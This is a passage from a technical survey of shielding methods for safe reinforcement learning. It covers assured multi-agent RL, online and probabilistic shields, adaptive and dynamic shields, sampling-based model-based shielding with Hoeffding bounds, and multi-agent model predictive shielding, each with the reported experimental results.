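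Their main theorem is that two games related by a stutter bisimulation satisfy the same formulas of weak PCTL, which is PCTL without "next" or time-limited "until". A guarantee that the probability of the cameras ever catching robot 1 is below 0.15 therefore carries over from the abstract game to the real one. This doesn't work for the probability of catching it within 50 steps, because one abstract move can stand for any number of real ones.

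The condition on intermediate states is hard for a team to meet. Suppose robot 1 must enter room A while robot 2 enters room B. In the abstract game, both arrive at once. In the building, robot 1 may arrive five steps earlier, and the joint state "robot 1 in room A, robot 2 still in the hall" belongs to neither the starting group nor the final one. Under the strict condition, robot 1 would have to wait at the door until both can enter together. A shield that enforced this would intervene all the time and make learning harder.

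During learning, the shield therefore uses a relaxed condition, in which each robot's own labels must change together but different robots may change at different times. The labels that describe the whole team, such as the collected flags, form a separate set. El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that fewer formulas survive this:

- any weak PCTL formula about a single robot's labels
- formulas about several robots, if their only temporal operator is "eventually"
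- formulas that contain only one label

"Robot 1 stays out of room A until robot 2 is in room B" is not on the list, since it uses "until" with the labels of two robots.

The entry on "eventually" needs care when the robots could get in each other's way. If the plan has robot 1 enter a narrow room as robot 2 leaves it, the two are never in the room together in the abstract game. In the building, robot 1 may enter before robot 2 leaves, and the relaxed condition permits this because each robot's label still changes only once. The proof compares the two games only when joint options begin and end, so it doesn't seem to cover a meeting in between. The flag task avoids this problem because its labels are permanent, and a robot stops navigating once the cameras have caught it or it has reached the goal. Collision avoidance would need the strict condition or an additional shield, because being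 in the same place even for a moment is a violation.

### Three robots, one acceptable plan

Nobody knows in advance how well the robots will learn to hide from the cameras, so El Mqirmi and colleagues use two versions of the abstract game. They check the safety requirements in a pessimistic version, where every crossing is direct, and the performance requirements in an optimistic version, where every crossing is hidden. A plan that passes the performance check can reach the required performance, but it may not if the robots learn badly.

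The highest detection probabilities aren't always the worst case for every robot. Suppose robot 3 makes a crossing with a detection risk of 0.21 only if robot 2 has survived one of its own. If robot 2 crosses directly, with a risk of 0.15, the cameras catch robot 3 with probability $0.85 \times 0.21$, about 0.18. If robot 2 hides and its risk falls to 0.05, that probability rises to about 0.20. A designer would have to rule out such plans or also check cases that mix high and low detection probabilities.

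The team generated 1,000 abstract joint policies and tested each one with the model checker Storm. Only one met all the requirements, although the method is supposed to give an operator several safe plans to choose from. The York version uses PRISM to search for plans with low cost and low risk, whereas arbitrary sampling could easily have missed every acceptable plan.

The robots then trained for 20,000 episodes with independent deep Q-learning, in which each robot has its own neural network. Whenever a robot chose an action that didn't fit the plan, the shield kept it in place and gave it a reward of −1. A robot received a reward of 1 for completing an option. After five independent training runs, the researchers tested each final policy 10,000 times. In the table, the verified values for being caught come from the pessimistic model and the other verified values from the optimistic one.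 The team's reward is one point for each flag and one for each robot that reaches the goal.

| Probability or value | Required | Verified for the plan | Learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras catch robot 1 | below 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Cameras catch robot 2 | below 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.118 |
| Cameras catch robot 3 | below 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.052 |
| Robot 1 reaches the goal | at least 0.85 | 1 | 0.986 |
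| Robot 2 reaches the goal | at least 0.8 | 0.884 | 0.873 |
| Robot 3 reaches the goal | at least 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.874 |
| All three reach the goal | at least 0.8 | 0.839 | 0.838 |
| Team's expected reward | at least 7 | 7.80 | 7.70 |

The cameras caught robots 2 and 3 much less often than the pessimistic model allows, which suggests the robots learnt to hide. The verified probability of 0.839 is the chance of surviving three hidden crossings with risks of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.05 ($0.95 \times 0.93 \times 0.95$), and the trained team came very close to it.

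Robot 3 did less well. The cameras caught it in about 5% of the tests, it reached the goal in 87%, and in about 7% neither happened. El Mqirmi and colleagues suspect that the small gaps between verified and learned values come from situations where the cameras had already caught a teammate. These were rare in training, so the remaining robots had little chance to learn what the plan required of them.

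To measure what the shield contributed, the researchers trained a second team on the same plan but without the shield, ending each episode as soon as a robot departed from the plan. This happened in 61% of the training episodes. The team's final policies were slightly worse than the shielded team's, with an expected reward of 7.55. A third team, with neither plan nor shield, reached only 5.33, and its robot 2 never arrived at the goal. That team also met the safety limits, but mainly because its robots didn't try to collect all the flags.

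### After the shield is switched off

El Mqirmi and colleagues switch the shield off after training, reasoning that the robots have learned from the penalties which actions are unsafe. They measured the values in the "learned" column this way. The theorem doesn't cover this phase, because it applies to behaviour that follows the plan, and without the shield only the neural networks keep the robots to it. Robot 3's results suggest that the robots don't always follow the plan in unusual situations.

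The remaining evidence is the test record, which is strong evidence for a limit such as 0.15. If the cameras never catch robot 1 in 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that the true probability is below about 0.0003. This holds only for the simulated building and its usual starting conditions, and the tests may include few of the rare situations in which a network is most likely to go wrong. No number of tests would be enough for a requirement that something must never happen. The York version avoids this problem by keeping its constraints in place.

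Another approach is to verify the trained networks themselves, as *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) does for agents that take turns. A small program passes each state to the network of the agent whose turn it is, so the team acts as a single policy. The tool then builds a model containing only the states that this policy can reach from the initial state. This model is a Markov chain, in which transitions are random but no choices remain, and Storm can compute the probability of any given event in it.

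This can save a lot of computation. One test modeled the end of a *Pokémon* battle between two agents with 20 hit points each. The full model had more than 31 million states and didn't fit into memory, but the trained policies reached only 6,720 states, which took 401 seconds to build and check. Analyzing a complete battle, starting from 100 hit points, still exceeded the 24-hour time limit.

In another test, three agents collected coins on a 4×4 grid where a collision ends the game. The check took 47 seconds and gave a collision probability of 0.36. Gross had not tried to train especially good agents, so this figure doesn't show how well the learning method can perform. The main difference is that assured reinforcement learning restricts the agents before and during training. Checking finished policies can't prevent accidents during training, and if the result is bad, the designer has to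 retrain the agents or add a shield.

The two methods could be used together, with a verified plan during training and a check of the networks before removing the shield. For the flag-collecting robots, this would require a version for agents that move simultaneously and an exact model of the building. The trained team would probably reach only a fraction of the 820 million states, but nobody has reported how many.

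## Online shielding: checking a few steps ahead while the system runs

Both the 2017 shield and assured reinforcement learning do their verification before the agent starts to act. Online shielding does it while the agent is running and checks only what could happen within the next few steps. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method for an agent that shares its space with other moving agents. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) added experiments on whether agents that train with such a shield learn to behave safely themselves.

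### Why a complete shield gets too large

Computing a shield in advance requires deciding whether to allow each action in every state, including states the agent will never enter. The number of states also grows steeply with each added agent, as in the flag-collecting building. Könighofer and colleagues run their tests on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, where the number of configurations grows exponentially with the snakes' length because a snake's body can bend at every crossing.

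Online shielding builds on the probabilistic shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018). Leaving out the rewards makes the safety model much smaller. One of the paper's examples is a service robot that inspects machines in a factory. If 50 machines each may or may not still need an inspection, a model with rewards has $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, versions of every arrangement of robots. Collisions don't depend on the inspections, so a safety model can omit the inspections. In the paper's experiments, the safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

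Even so, their shield for a setting with four other agents took about six hours to compute on a laptop, with a horizon of only 10 steps. The computation considered one other agent at a time, and the shield combined the results at run time. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, from 2026, also computes its shields in advance. It lists every state individually, so it only works for small state spaces.

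### Using the time between two decisions

Many agents don't have to decide at every step. A service robot that has entered a corridor has nothing to choose until it reaches the far end, and online shielding uses this time to check the options at the next junction. As soon as the robot enters the corridor, the shield starts four steps of work:

1. It works out where the other agents may be when the robot arrives. If the corridor is five cells long, the others also move five cells. Whenever one of them reaches a junction, a behaviour model gives the probability of each turn.
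2. It builds a local model, which starts from the present positions, includes all these possible arrivals and continues for $h$ further steps. In those steps, the robot may choose freely at every junction.
3. For each corridor $t$ that the robot could take next, it computes $\mathrm{val}(t)$, the smallest achievable probability of a violation in the local model if the robot takes $t$. This assumes that the robot always chooses the safest option afterwards.
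4. It compares $\mathrm{val}(t)$ with a threshold and blocks the corridors that are too risky.

The third step works backwards from the bad states, as in any probabilistic model checking. It takes little computation here because each state in the local model includes the number of steps since the start, so the model has no loops and a single backward pass computes all the values.

The value of a corridor is an average over the possible positions of the other agents. Suppose another robot will turn left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, and entering the same corridor as that robot leads to a collision half the time. The left corridor then has a value of 0.3 and the right corridor 0.2. If the robot turns right, the risk becomes 0 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The shield therefore updates its values whenever another agent makes a decision, if there is time. The local model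 already contains the new situation as one of its states, so the shield can reuse most of its earlier computation. A corridor with a value of zero keeps that value, because it was safe whatever the other agents did.

Jansen and colleagues build the behaviour models by observing the other agents in small arenas and counting their moves. They group the robot's positions into zones relative to the other agent, such as "near" and "far" or "north" and "south". If a transporter at a junction turned north in 70 of 100 cases in which the robot was near, the model gives this turn a probability of 0.7 for that zone. The zones reduce the data needed and let the model be reused for other floor plans, but only if the transporter reacts the same way to a robot anywhere in the zone.

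The online version uses even simpler models, in which the probabilities depend only on the junction. According to Könighofer and colleagues, more complex behaviour would hardly affect the computing time but would make the models harder to obtain. They call the other agents "adversaries", but these agents move at random, and agents that tried to cause collisions would require a different model.

The method also has no upper limit on its computing time. If the robot reaches the junction before the shield has finished, it must be able to wait there. Könighofer and colleagues recommend online shielding only where the average time between decisions is longer than the average check takes. If an agent had to make a decision at every step, the shield would have almost no time to compute, and the local model would become too large.

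### A threshold relative to the safest option

Let $\mathrm{optval}$ be the lowest value among the available options. The shield allows option $t$ if

$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{val}(t) \le \mathrm{optval}$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1$, the shield allows only the safest option, or several if they are equally safe. A lower $\delta$ allows more. The table shows the highest risk that the rule permits.

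| Risk of the safest option | $\delta = 1$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Jansen and colleagues introduced this rule because in some states every action is risky, and a fixed limit could block them all. A relative threshold never blocks the safest action. The conference version of the work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), reports that agents with such a shield needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes in both the arcade game *Pac-Man* and a task with service robots.

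The rule can be oddly strict or lenient, though. If a risk-free option exists, any $\delta$ above 0 forbids even a risk of one in a billion. If the safest option has a risk of 0.4, a $\delta$ of 0.5 permits risks up to 0.8. The online version also includes the risk of a collision in the robot's current corridor. Suppose two options have risks of 0.01 and 0.04, so that a $\delta$ of 0.5 blocks the second. If the current corridor adds an unavoidable risk of 0.05, the totals become about 0.06 and 0.09, and the second option passes.

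The papers also describe the rule in words that don't match the formula. Jansen et al. and Könighofer et al. both write that the shield blocks any action that raises the risk by more than $\delta$ above the minimum. A larger $\delta$ would make the shield more lenient under that rule, but under the formula it makes the shield stricter, as both groups also state.

Alternatively, the shield can use an absolute limit $\lambda$ and allow $t$ if $\mathrm{val}(t) \le \lambda$. If no option meets the limit, the shield allows only the safest one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* uses the same rule but calls the limit $\delta$, so in that paper a larger $\delta$ does make the shield more lenient. Neither kind of threshold caps the risk in a state where even the safest option is dangerous. The shield has to keep the agent out of such states, and whether it can do so depends on the horizon.

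### How far ahead the shield must look

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at speed 4 and a wall occupies the sixth cell ahead. The vehicle can lower its speed by 1 before each move. If it brakes as hard as it can, this happens:

| Move | Speed after braking | Distance to the wall after the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 (crash) |

A shield with a horizon of 1 or 2 finds no collision and accepts the starting state, but a horizon of 3 shows that the state is unrecoverable. With a horizon of 1, the shield detects the danger only when the vehicle has slowed to speed 2 and is one cell from the wall. Every action then leads to a crash, so the shield chooses the safest one, braking, and the vehicle hits the wall at speed 1.

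Rejecting the starting state helps only if the vehicle hasn't entered it yet. The shield must therefore check four steps ahead from the previous decision, one to reach the state and three beyond it.

For a single vehicle and fixed obstacles, the top speed determines the required horizon. A vehicle braking as hard as possible from speed $v$ moves $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$, and so on down to 1, and then stands still. It travels $v(v-1)/2$ cells in total, and any crash happens within the first $v-1$ moves. If the top speed is $V$, checking the next action and $V-1$ further steps therefore finds every unrecoverable state.

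The argument extends to any system with finitely many states, as long as the shield allows no risk. Let $W_h$ be the set of states from which the agent can surely avoid a violation for $h$ steps. In the cart example, these are the sets left after each round of the computation. The sets stop shrinking after some round $N$, and $W_N$ is the winning region. A check that looks $N$ steps beyond the next action therefore gives the same answer as the full safety game. The cart has 28 states, but its $N$ is only 2.

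It is hard to find $N$ without solving the full game, which online shielding is meant to avoid. A designer can sometimes derive $N$ from physical facts such as the braking distance. This becomes harder when other agents move, because a robot that has stopped in a narrow corridor isn't safe from a transporter that keeps going. Designers can also require that a simple backup policy can take over wherever the check ends, or make longer horizons practical by sampling possible futures instead of listing them all.

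Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring junctions. The check then covers the whole next corridor but doesn't guarantee that the robot can avoid a violation afterwards. In their 2025 review of shielding, Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs. The last of these is closest to the condition derived above.

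If every step carries some risk, an unlimited horizon doesn't help the shield choose between actions, because the probability of eventually failing is 1 for all of them. Errors in the model can also add up as the shield looks further ahead.

### Small risks that add up

Even with a long horizon, accepted risks accumulate, as in the earlier example of an agent that takes a 10% risk four times. Suppose the limit $\lambda$ is 0.01, and at each of 100 junctions the robot takes a corridor with a 1% chance of a collision. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision is

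$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

To keep the total at 1%, the limit for each decision would have to be about 0.0001.

The limit does bound the total chance of a collision. A collision before the next junction counts towards $\mathrm{val}(t)$ whatever the robot does later. If the horizon covers the stretch up to that junction, the chance of a collision there is at most $\lambda$, and over $n$ decisions the total is at most $n\lambda$, even if the risks aren't independent. This only holds while some option meets the limit at every junction. If the shield once has to fall back on a safest option with a risk of 0.4, the bound no longer applies. Even with a strict limit, a horizon that is too short can break the bound by letting the robot enter states where no option meets the limit.

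Limiting the risk of a whole run requires a different shield. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall limit the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state, assuming the safety-relevant dynamics are known. Their guarantee covers training as well as the finished policy. They compute it by value iteration, the repeated backward calculation used in model checking, because the usual method, linear programming, doesn't scale well.

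### Experiments with two snakes

In the two-player game, a snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off the other snake. It can choose a direction only at crossings. The shield must keep the snake's head from hitting the other snake or its own body, and it does its computations with the model checker Storm.

Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 checks for snakes of length 10 and 15 and horizons from 10 to 29. Up to a horizon of 17, every check took less than a second. At a horizon of 20, the average was below one second, but the slowest check took about three seconds. Close to 30, the average rose above 10 seconds and the slowest checks took minutes. That is too slow for a game but could be acceptable for a factory robot whose task takes several minutes. The six hours for the offline shield aren't directly comparable, since that shield covered a different setting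 with more agents.

The time grows exponentially with the horizon. Könighofer and colleagues estimate the number of states in the local model as at most proportional to

$$h \cdot l^{\,n_a} \cdot l^{\,n_e}$$

where $l$ is the length of the snakes, and $n_a$ and $n_e$ are the numbers of decision points that the two snakes can reach within the horizon. With a length of 10 and three decision points each, this is $h$ million. A third snake would multiply it by 1,000. The estimate is pessimistic about length, since going from 10 to 15 should increase it elevenfold but hardly changed the measured times. The tests never included a third snake, so they don't show how many agents the method can handle.

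The first learning experiment used a simple Q-learner and a horizon of 15. The shielded snake never lost a game through a collision during training. After training, with the shield still on, it won 96 of 100 games, while a snake that trained and played without a shield won 54. This comparison overstates the shield's benefit, because the learner's only input was the distance to the next apple. The unshielded snake had no information about the other snake and couldn't have learnt to avoid it.

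Later experiments used a neural network that receives the map and the positions of both snakes and the apples. Some of the snakes trained with an "informed" shield, which penalizes the learner by 100 for each action the shield blocks. Every kind of shield raised rewards during training. For a cautious snake that earned its rewards mainly by eating apples, an informed shield with $\lambda = 0.5$ worked slightly better than one with $\lambda = 0.01$. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, which gave the other snake time to finish first.

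A second, more reckless snake earned most of its reward by winning, which encouraged it to cut off its opponent. Könighofer and colleagues tested each final policy in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one ($\lambda = 0.01$).

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Average reward without | Average reward with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
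| Shield, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

When tested without a shield, the snakes that had trained with one did worst. As with the cart, blocked actions can look harmless to the learner. Penalties from an informed shield narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalty comes too early, because it attaches to an action that could lead to a collision several steps later and not to the action that directly causes the collision. Like Alshiekh and colleagues, they conclude that the shield has to stay on after training. The flag-collecting robots did well without their shield, but the snake results show that penalties don't always make it possible to remove one.

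With a shield, all four snakes won about equally often, and the differences between them could be due to chance. None of them lost through a collision. A snake that received its shield only after training did as well as the others, so in this game shielding during training made it safer and more rewarding but didn't produce a better final player.

### Two thresholds on a slippery floor

*Easy-to-Use Shielding* compares shield thresholds in a small grid world where a slippery floor borders on lava. On slippery tiles, the agent slides north or south, depending on the tile's tilt, with probability 0.1. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava. The shields limit the probability of reaching the lava over an unlimited number of steps to 0.01 or 0.001.

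With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely slid into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but slid into the lava throughout training. The results are averages over five runs.

In this world, the threshold acts as a minimum distance from the lava. If the agent can enter the lava only by sliding several times in a row, each extra tile of distance cuts the risk to about a tenth. The stricter threshold then keeps the agent roughly one tile farther away, which matters little on a wide floor but could block a narrow path, as the strictest threshold did for the delivery drone.

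### When the other agents change their behaviour

Online shielding takes new positions into account immediately, but the probabilities in its behaviour models stay fixed. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) re-estimates such probabilities at run time. Its shields overrule traffic-light controllers to minimise a combination of the imbalance between the queues in the two directions and a penalty for each intervention. They therefore improve performance rather than enforce a safety limit.

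For each situation and action, the shield keeps a count $\alpha_j$ for every possible next situation $j$. After each observation, it multiplies all these counts by a memory factor $m$ below 1 and adds 1 to the count of the situation that occurred. The estimated probability of $j$ is

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

In an example with 162 possible next situations, all counts start at 1 and $m$ is 0.9. A single observation raises the estimated probability of the observed situation from about 0.006 to 0.013.

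The main experiments used a much shorter memory, with $m = 0.3$. After many observations, the latest one makes up 70% of the estimate, and everything before the last five makes up about 0.2%. At a traffic light, a poor estimate only increases waiting time. If a shield meant to prevent collisions had so short a memory, it would soon assign almost zero probability to a rare but dangerous move.

The queues can grow without limit, so the model initially treats all queues of three or more cars alike and raises this cut-off when longer queues appear. The shield is recomputed from the updated model every 500 seconds. In one simulation, the traffic shifted until 65% of the cars came from one direction, which the controller's fixed 20-second phases couldn't handle. The adaptive shields reduced the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. They had a similar effect at six crossings in a simulation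 of Helsinki, where a blocked highway diverted cars onto smaller roads.

With a cut-off of nine cars, the new method computed a shield in 0.16 seconds. An earlier method that treated the controller as an opponent took 632 seconds, and with a cut-off of ten it exceeded the 900-second limit. The new method is faster because it assumes the controller acts according to probabilities, which the shield can estimate.

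The threshold can also change at run time. In their review, Könighofer and colleagues suggest tightening it when an agent's new behaviour brings it close to unsafe states and relaxing it as the agent becomes more proficient. The snake experiments are a reason for caution, because good results with the shield on were a poor guide to how the snakes would behave without it.

### When the specification changes

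A robot exploring an unknown building discovers obstacles only when they come within sensor range, so its safety specification keeps changing. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, divide the square that the robot can see into cells. Before the robot starts, they compute one shield for each cell, for the case where that cell contains an obstacle. Their coarsest grid has 400 cells, so preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles would mean computing $2^{400}$ shields.

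At run time, the robot sees which cells contain obstacles and may take only actions that all the corresponding shields allow. Sometimes no action remains, for example if one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The method therefore treats states with no permitted action as unsafe and solves the resulting safety game. This is faster than starting from scratch because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions. It also ensures that a permitted action always remains, which Carr and colleagues didn't prove for their divided shields.

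The guarantee holds for any number of steps because the shield treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle. The robot must therefore always be able to stay within the area it can currently see. After each move, it sees a slightly different square. If a newly discovered obstacle makes it impossible to find a shield for the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the previous shield until a new one is available. The proof that the previous shield remains valid relies on obstacles not moving, so it doesn't cover other robots.

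Preparing the shields took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. At run time, the average computation per step took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. But the simulated robot chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, so a physical robot with the same control cycle would often have to wait for its shield. In some simulations, the robot also got stuck.

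## Checks by simulation, with a backup policy to fall back on

Online shielding calculates the risk of an action by working through every state in a local model. A shield can instead estimate the risk by simulating the near future many times and counting the runs that end in a violation. The amount of computation depends on the number and length of the runs, not the number of states, so the method also suits robots with continuous positions and speeds, or agents that see only images. If too many runs fail, a backup policy, such as braking, takes over to try to bring the system to safety.

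### Sampling from a learned model

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) also needs no hand-built model. Designers only have to label each state the agent visits as safe or unsafe. From this experience, the existing algorithm DreamerV3 learns a world model, a neural network that compresses what the agent sees into a compact state and predicts the next state and reward. Goodall and Belardinelli extend the model to predict safety violations as well. The agent then trains two policies inside the world model, a task policy that maximises reward and a backup policy that ignores reward and minimises predicted violations.

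Before each real action, the shield simulates $m$ runs from the present state. Each run starts with the proposed action and continues with the task policy. If $\tilde\mu$ is the share of runs without a violation, the shield accepts the action when

$$\tilde\mu \ge 1 - \Delta + \epsilon$$

where $\Delta$ is the highest acceptable risk within the horizon and $\epsilon$ is a margin for errors in the estimate. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

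The runs are only 15 steps long because prediction errors build up in longer ones. To extend the horizon to 30 steps, the shield applies safety critics to the final state of each run. These are networks trained to estimate what violations will follow from a state if the task policy continues to act.

### How many runs are enough

Let $\mu$ be the true probability that a run stays safe. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of $m$ independent runs is far from it:

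$$P(|\tilde\mu - \mu| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

If this chance may be at most $\delta$, solving for $m$ gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For 99% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.01 and the logarithm is about 5.3. An error of 0.05 then requires about 1,060 runs, and an error of 0.01 requires about 26,500, which is 25 times as many.

The inequality gives a looser bound than necessary when failures are rare. If none of 512 runs fails, we can be 99% confident that the risk is below 0.9%, because a higher risk would produce 512 safe runs less than 1% of the time. But confirming a risk below 1 in 100,000 this way takes about 460,000 runs without a failure, and the shield would have to repeat them before every action.

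The confidence level also applies to each check separately. Over 1,000 steps, a shield with 99% confidence per check may have a risk estimate that is off by more than $\epsilon$ about ten times.

### Error in the learned model

The calculation so far assumes that the runs come from the true dynamics. If a car's model doesn't include ice, a million runs will give a precise estimate of how often the car stops in time, but that estimate will be too high for icy roads.

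Goodall and Belardinelli's second theorem applies to learned models. It requires that, in every state, the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of next states be at most $\epsilon/n$, where $n$ is the horizon. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The proof allows half of the total error to come from the model and half from sampling. Halving the sampling error quadruples the number of runs needed, to about 4,240 for a total error of 0.05 and 106,000 for 0.01.

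This condition seems too loose by a factor of two. Suppose the real chance of a violation is $\epsilon/n$ at every step, while the model predicts no risk. Over $n$ steps the real risk is almost $\epsilon$, so the model's error uses up nearly the whole margin and leaves little room for sampling error. Requiring a distance of at most $\epsilon/(2n)$ solves the problem. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) states the condition with a different measure of distance, and that version does imply the $\epsilon/(2n)$ bound.

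For an error of 0.05 and a horizon of 30 steps, the distance must then be below about 0.0008 in every state. The 2023 paper also gives a formula for how much experience is needed to reach a given accuracy when the number of states is finite. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, the formula gives about 186 million trials of each action in each cell. This is the worst case, and far fewer trials would normally be enough. Goodall and Belardinelli call the accuracy assumption strong and suggest that it may only have to hold in the states that matter for safety. But a working shield keeps the agent away from many of those states, so the agent collects little data about them.

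Other methods include the learning error in the guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, as described earlier, build their shield for the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. *ProSh* uses a learned critic to estimate the future safety cost of the backup policy and has a guarantee that holds up to a slack of

$$\frac{\gamma_c\,\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the critic's error and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs. If $\gamma_c$ is 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the critic becomes a slack of 0.099. The slack shrinks to zero as the critic improves.

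### Fewer violations, but not none

Goodall and Belardinelli tested their first version on five Atari games, with 512 runs per check, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.09$, so the shield accepted an action only if at least 507 of the 512 runs were safe. If the model were exact, the estimate would be within $\epsilon$ of the true probability with more than 99.9% confidence, but the formula for learned models gives only about 75%.

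The table compares the shielded agent with plain DreamerV3 and with a version that adjusts a penalty for violations during training.

| Game | Violations, plain | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, plain | Best score, shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
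| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Each agent trained only once, for 10 million steps, so some of these differences could be due to chance. In *Enduro*, an older algorithm without a shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent, 108,000. Unlike the 2017 shield for *Seaquest*, which had direct access to the simulator, this one works from the screen and also has to prevent hits on the submarine. Its model, critics and backup policy all start untrained, so it offers few guarantees early in training.

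The 2024 paper switches to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with continuous movement. There, the robot can get stuck because the task policy keeps steering towards a goal behind a hazard while the backup policy keeps braking. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also penalise the task policy for predicted violations. In the easiest task, the robot with the simplest penalty had 9,354 violations in a million frames, or almost one per 100 frames, compared with 24,996 for the baseline without a shield. Its average return was 17.3, compared with 19.2 for the baseline. The results are averages over five training runs. When training continued for 10 million frames, the policy with the simplest penalty became unstable. Two more elaborate penalties, which also weaken the learning signal from unsafe behaviour, worked better.

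### Simulating the backup policy instead

Approximate model-based shielding predicts what the task policy would do if the shield never intervened again. It may therefore stop a robot because of a predicted collision 25 steps away, even though the robot would have time to brake later. It also hands control to the backup policy without checking that this policy can still prevent the collision.

Model predictive shielding simulates the backup policy and accepts an action if that policy could still bring the system to safety afterwards. A state from which it can do so is called recoverable. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extended the method to teams of robots that steer and accelerate. Its backup policy brakes each robot as hard as possible and then keeps it still. A state is recoverable if all the robots can stop in this way without a collision.

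The guarantee has no time limit. If the current state is recoverable, the team can brake, and the state after the first step of braking is also recoverable. The shield therefore always has at least one acceptable choice, and by induction the team never collides. This resolves the difficulty with short horizons, because the simulated run ends with every robot stopped, after which no collision can occur.

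The simulation must be long enough for a robot to brake to a stop. In the experiments, the top speed is 3 and the strongest deceleration is 1, so stopping takes at most 3 seconds. With steps of 0.025 seconds, that is 120 steps, which is the limit Zhang and colleagues use. Stopping from top speed would take 4.5 units, but the arena is only 2 units wide. A robot with 0.5 units of free space ahead is recoverable only if its speed is at most about 1.

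These limits depend on the backup policy. A robot that could swerve as well as brake might be able to approach an obstacle faster, but the shield can allow this only if the backup policy includes swerving.

### Braking as few robots as possible

If a shield treats the whole team as one system, a single robot in danger makes every robot brake. MAMPS, short for multi-agent model predictive shielding, looks for a combination in which most of the team can continue:

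1. It starts with every robot using its learned policy and simulates one step, followed by braking for the whole team.
2. If any robots would collide before they could stop, it switches those robots to the backup policy for the coming step.
3. It repeats the simulation with the new combination, because a robot that brakes may now be in the way of another.
4. If a combination still fails but there are no more robots to switch, it makes the whole team brake.

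Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three robots. The middle robot is heading for an obstacle, so it has to brake. The robot on the right would then run into the middle one, so it has to brake too. The robot on the left can carry on.

This search takes at most $N+1$ checks for $N$ robots, while trying every combination would take up to $2^N$. For a team of 30, that is at most 31 checks instead of up to about a billion. However, the search doesn't always find the smallest number of robots to stop. When two robots are about to collide, it switches both to the backup policy, even if one of them braking would be enough.

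The tests used three or four robots with three or four obstacles, and ran 500 episodes for each setting. With four robots and four obstacles, the learned policies alone kept a robot safe for a whole episode less than half the time, although their training included a penalty for collisions. There were no collisions with MAMPS or with the simpler version that stops the whole team. Robots reached their goals much more often with MAMPS than with the simpler version, in some settings about ten times as often. In teams of three, robots with MAMPS reached their goals almost as often as robots without a shield. In teams of four, they reached them much less often than robots without a shield, probably because they had to brake for each other more.

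The proof requires an exact, deterministic model and a single program that has access to every robot's state and controls the whole team. It also relies on every robot braking when the shield sends the command.

### Recoverability without a known model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the known dynamics with a learned statistical model that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely.

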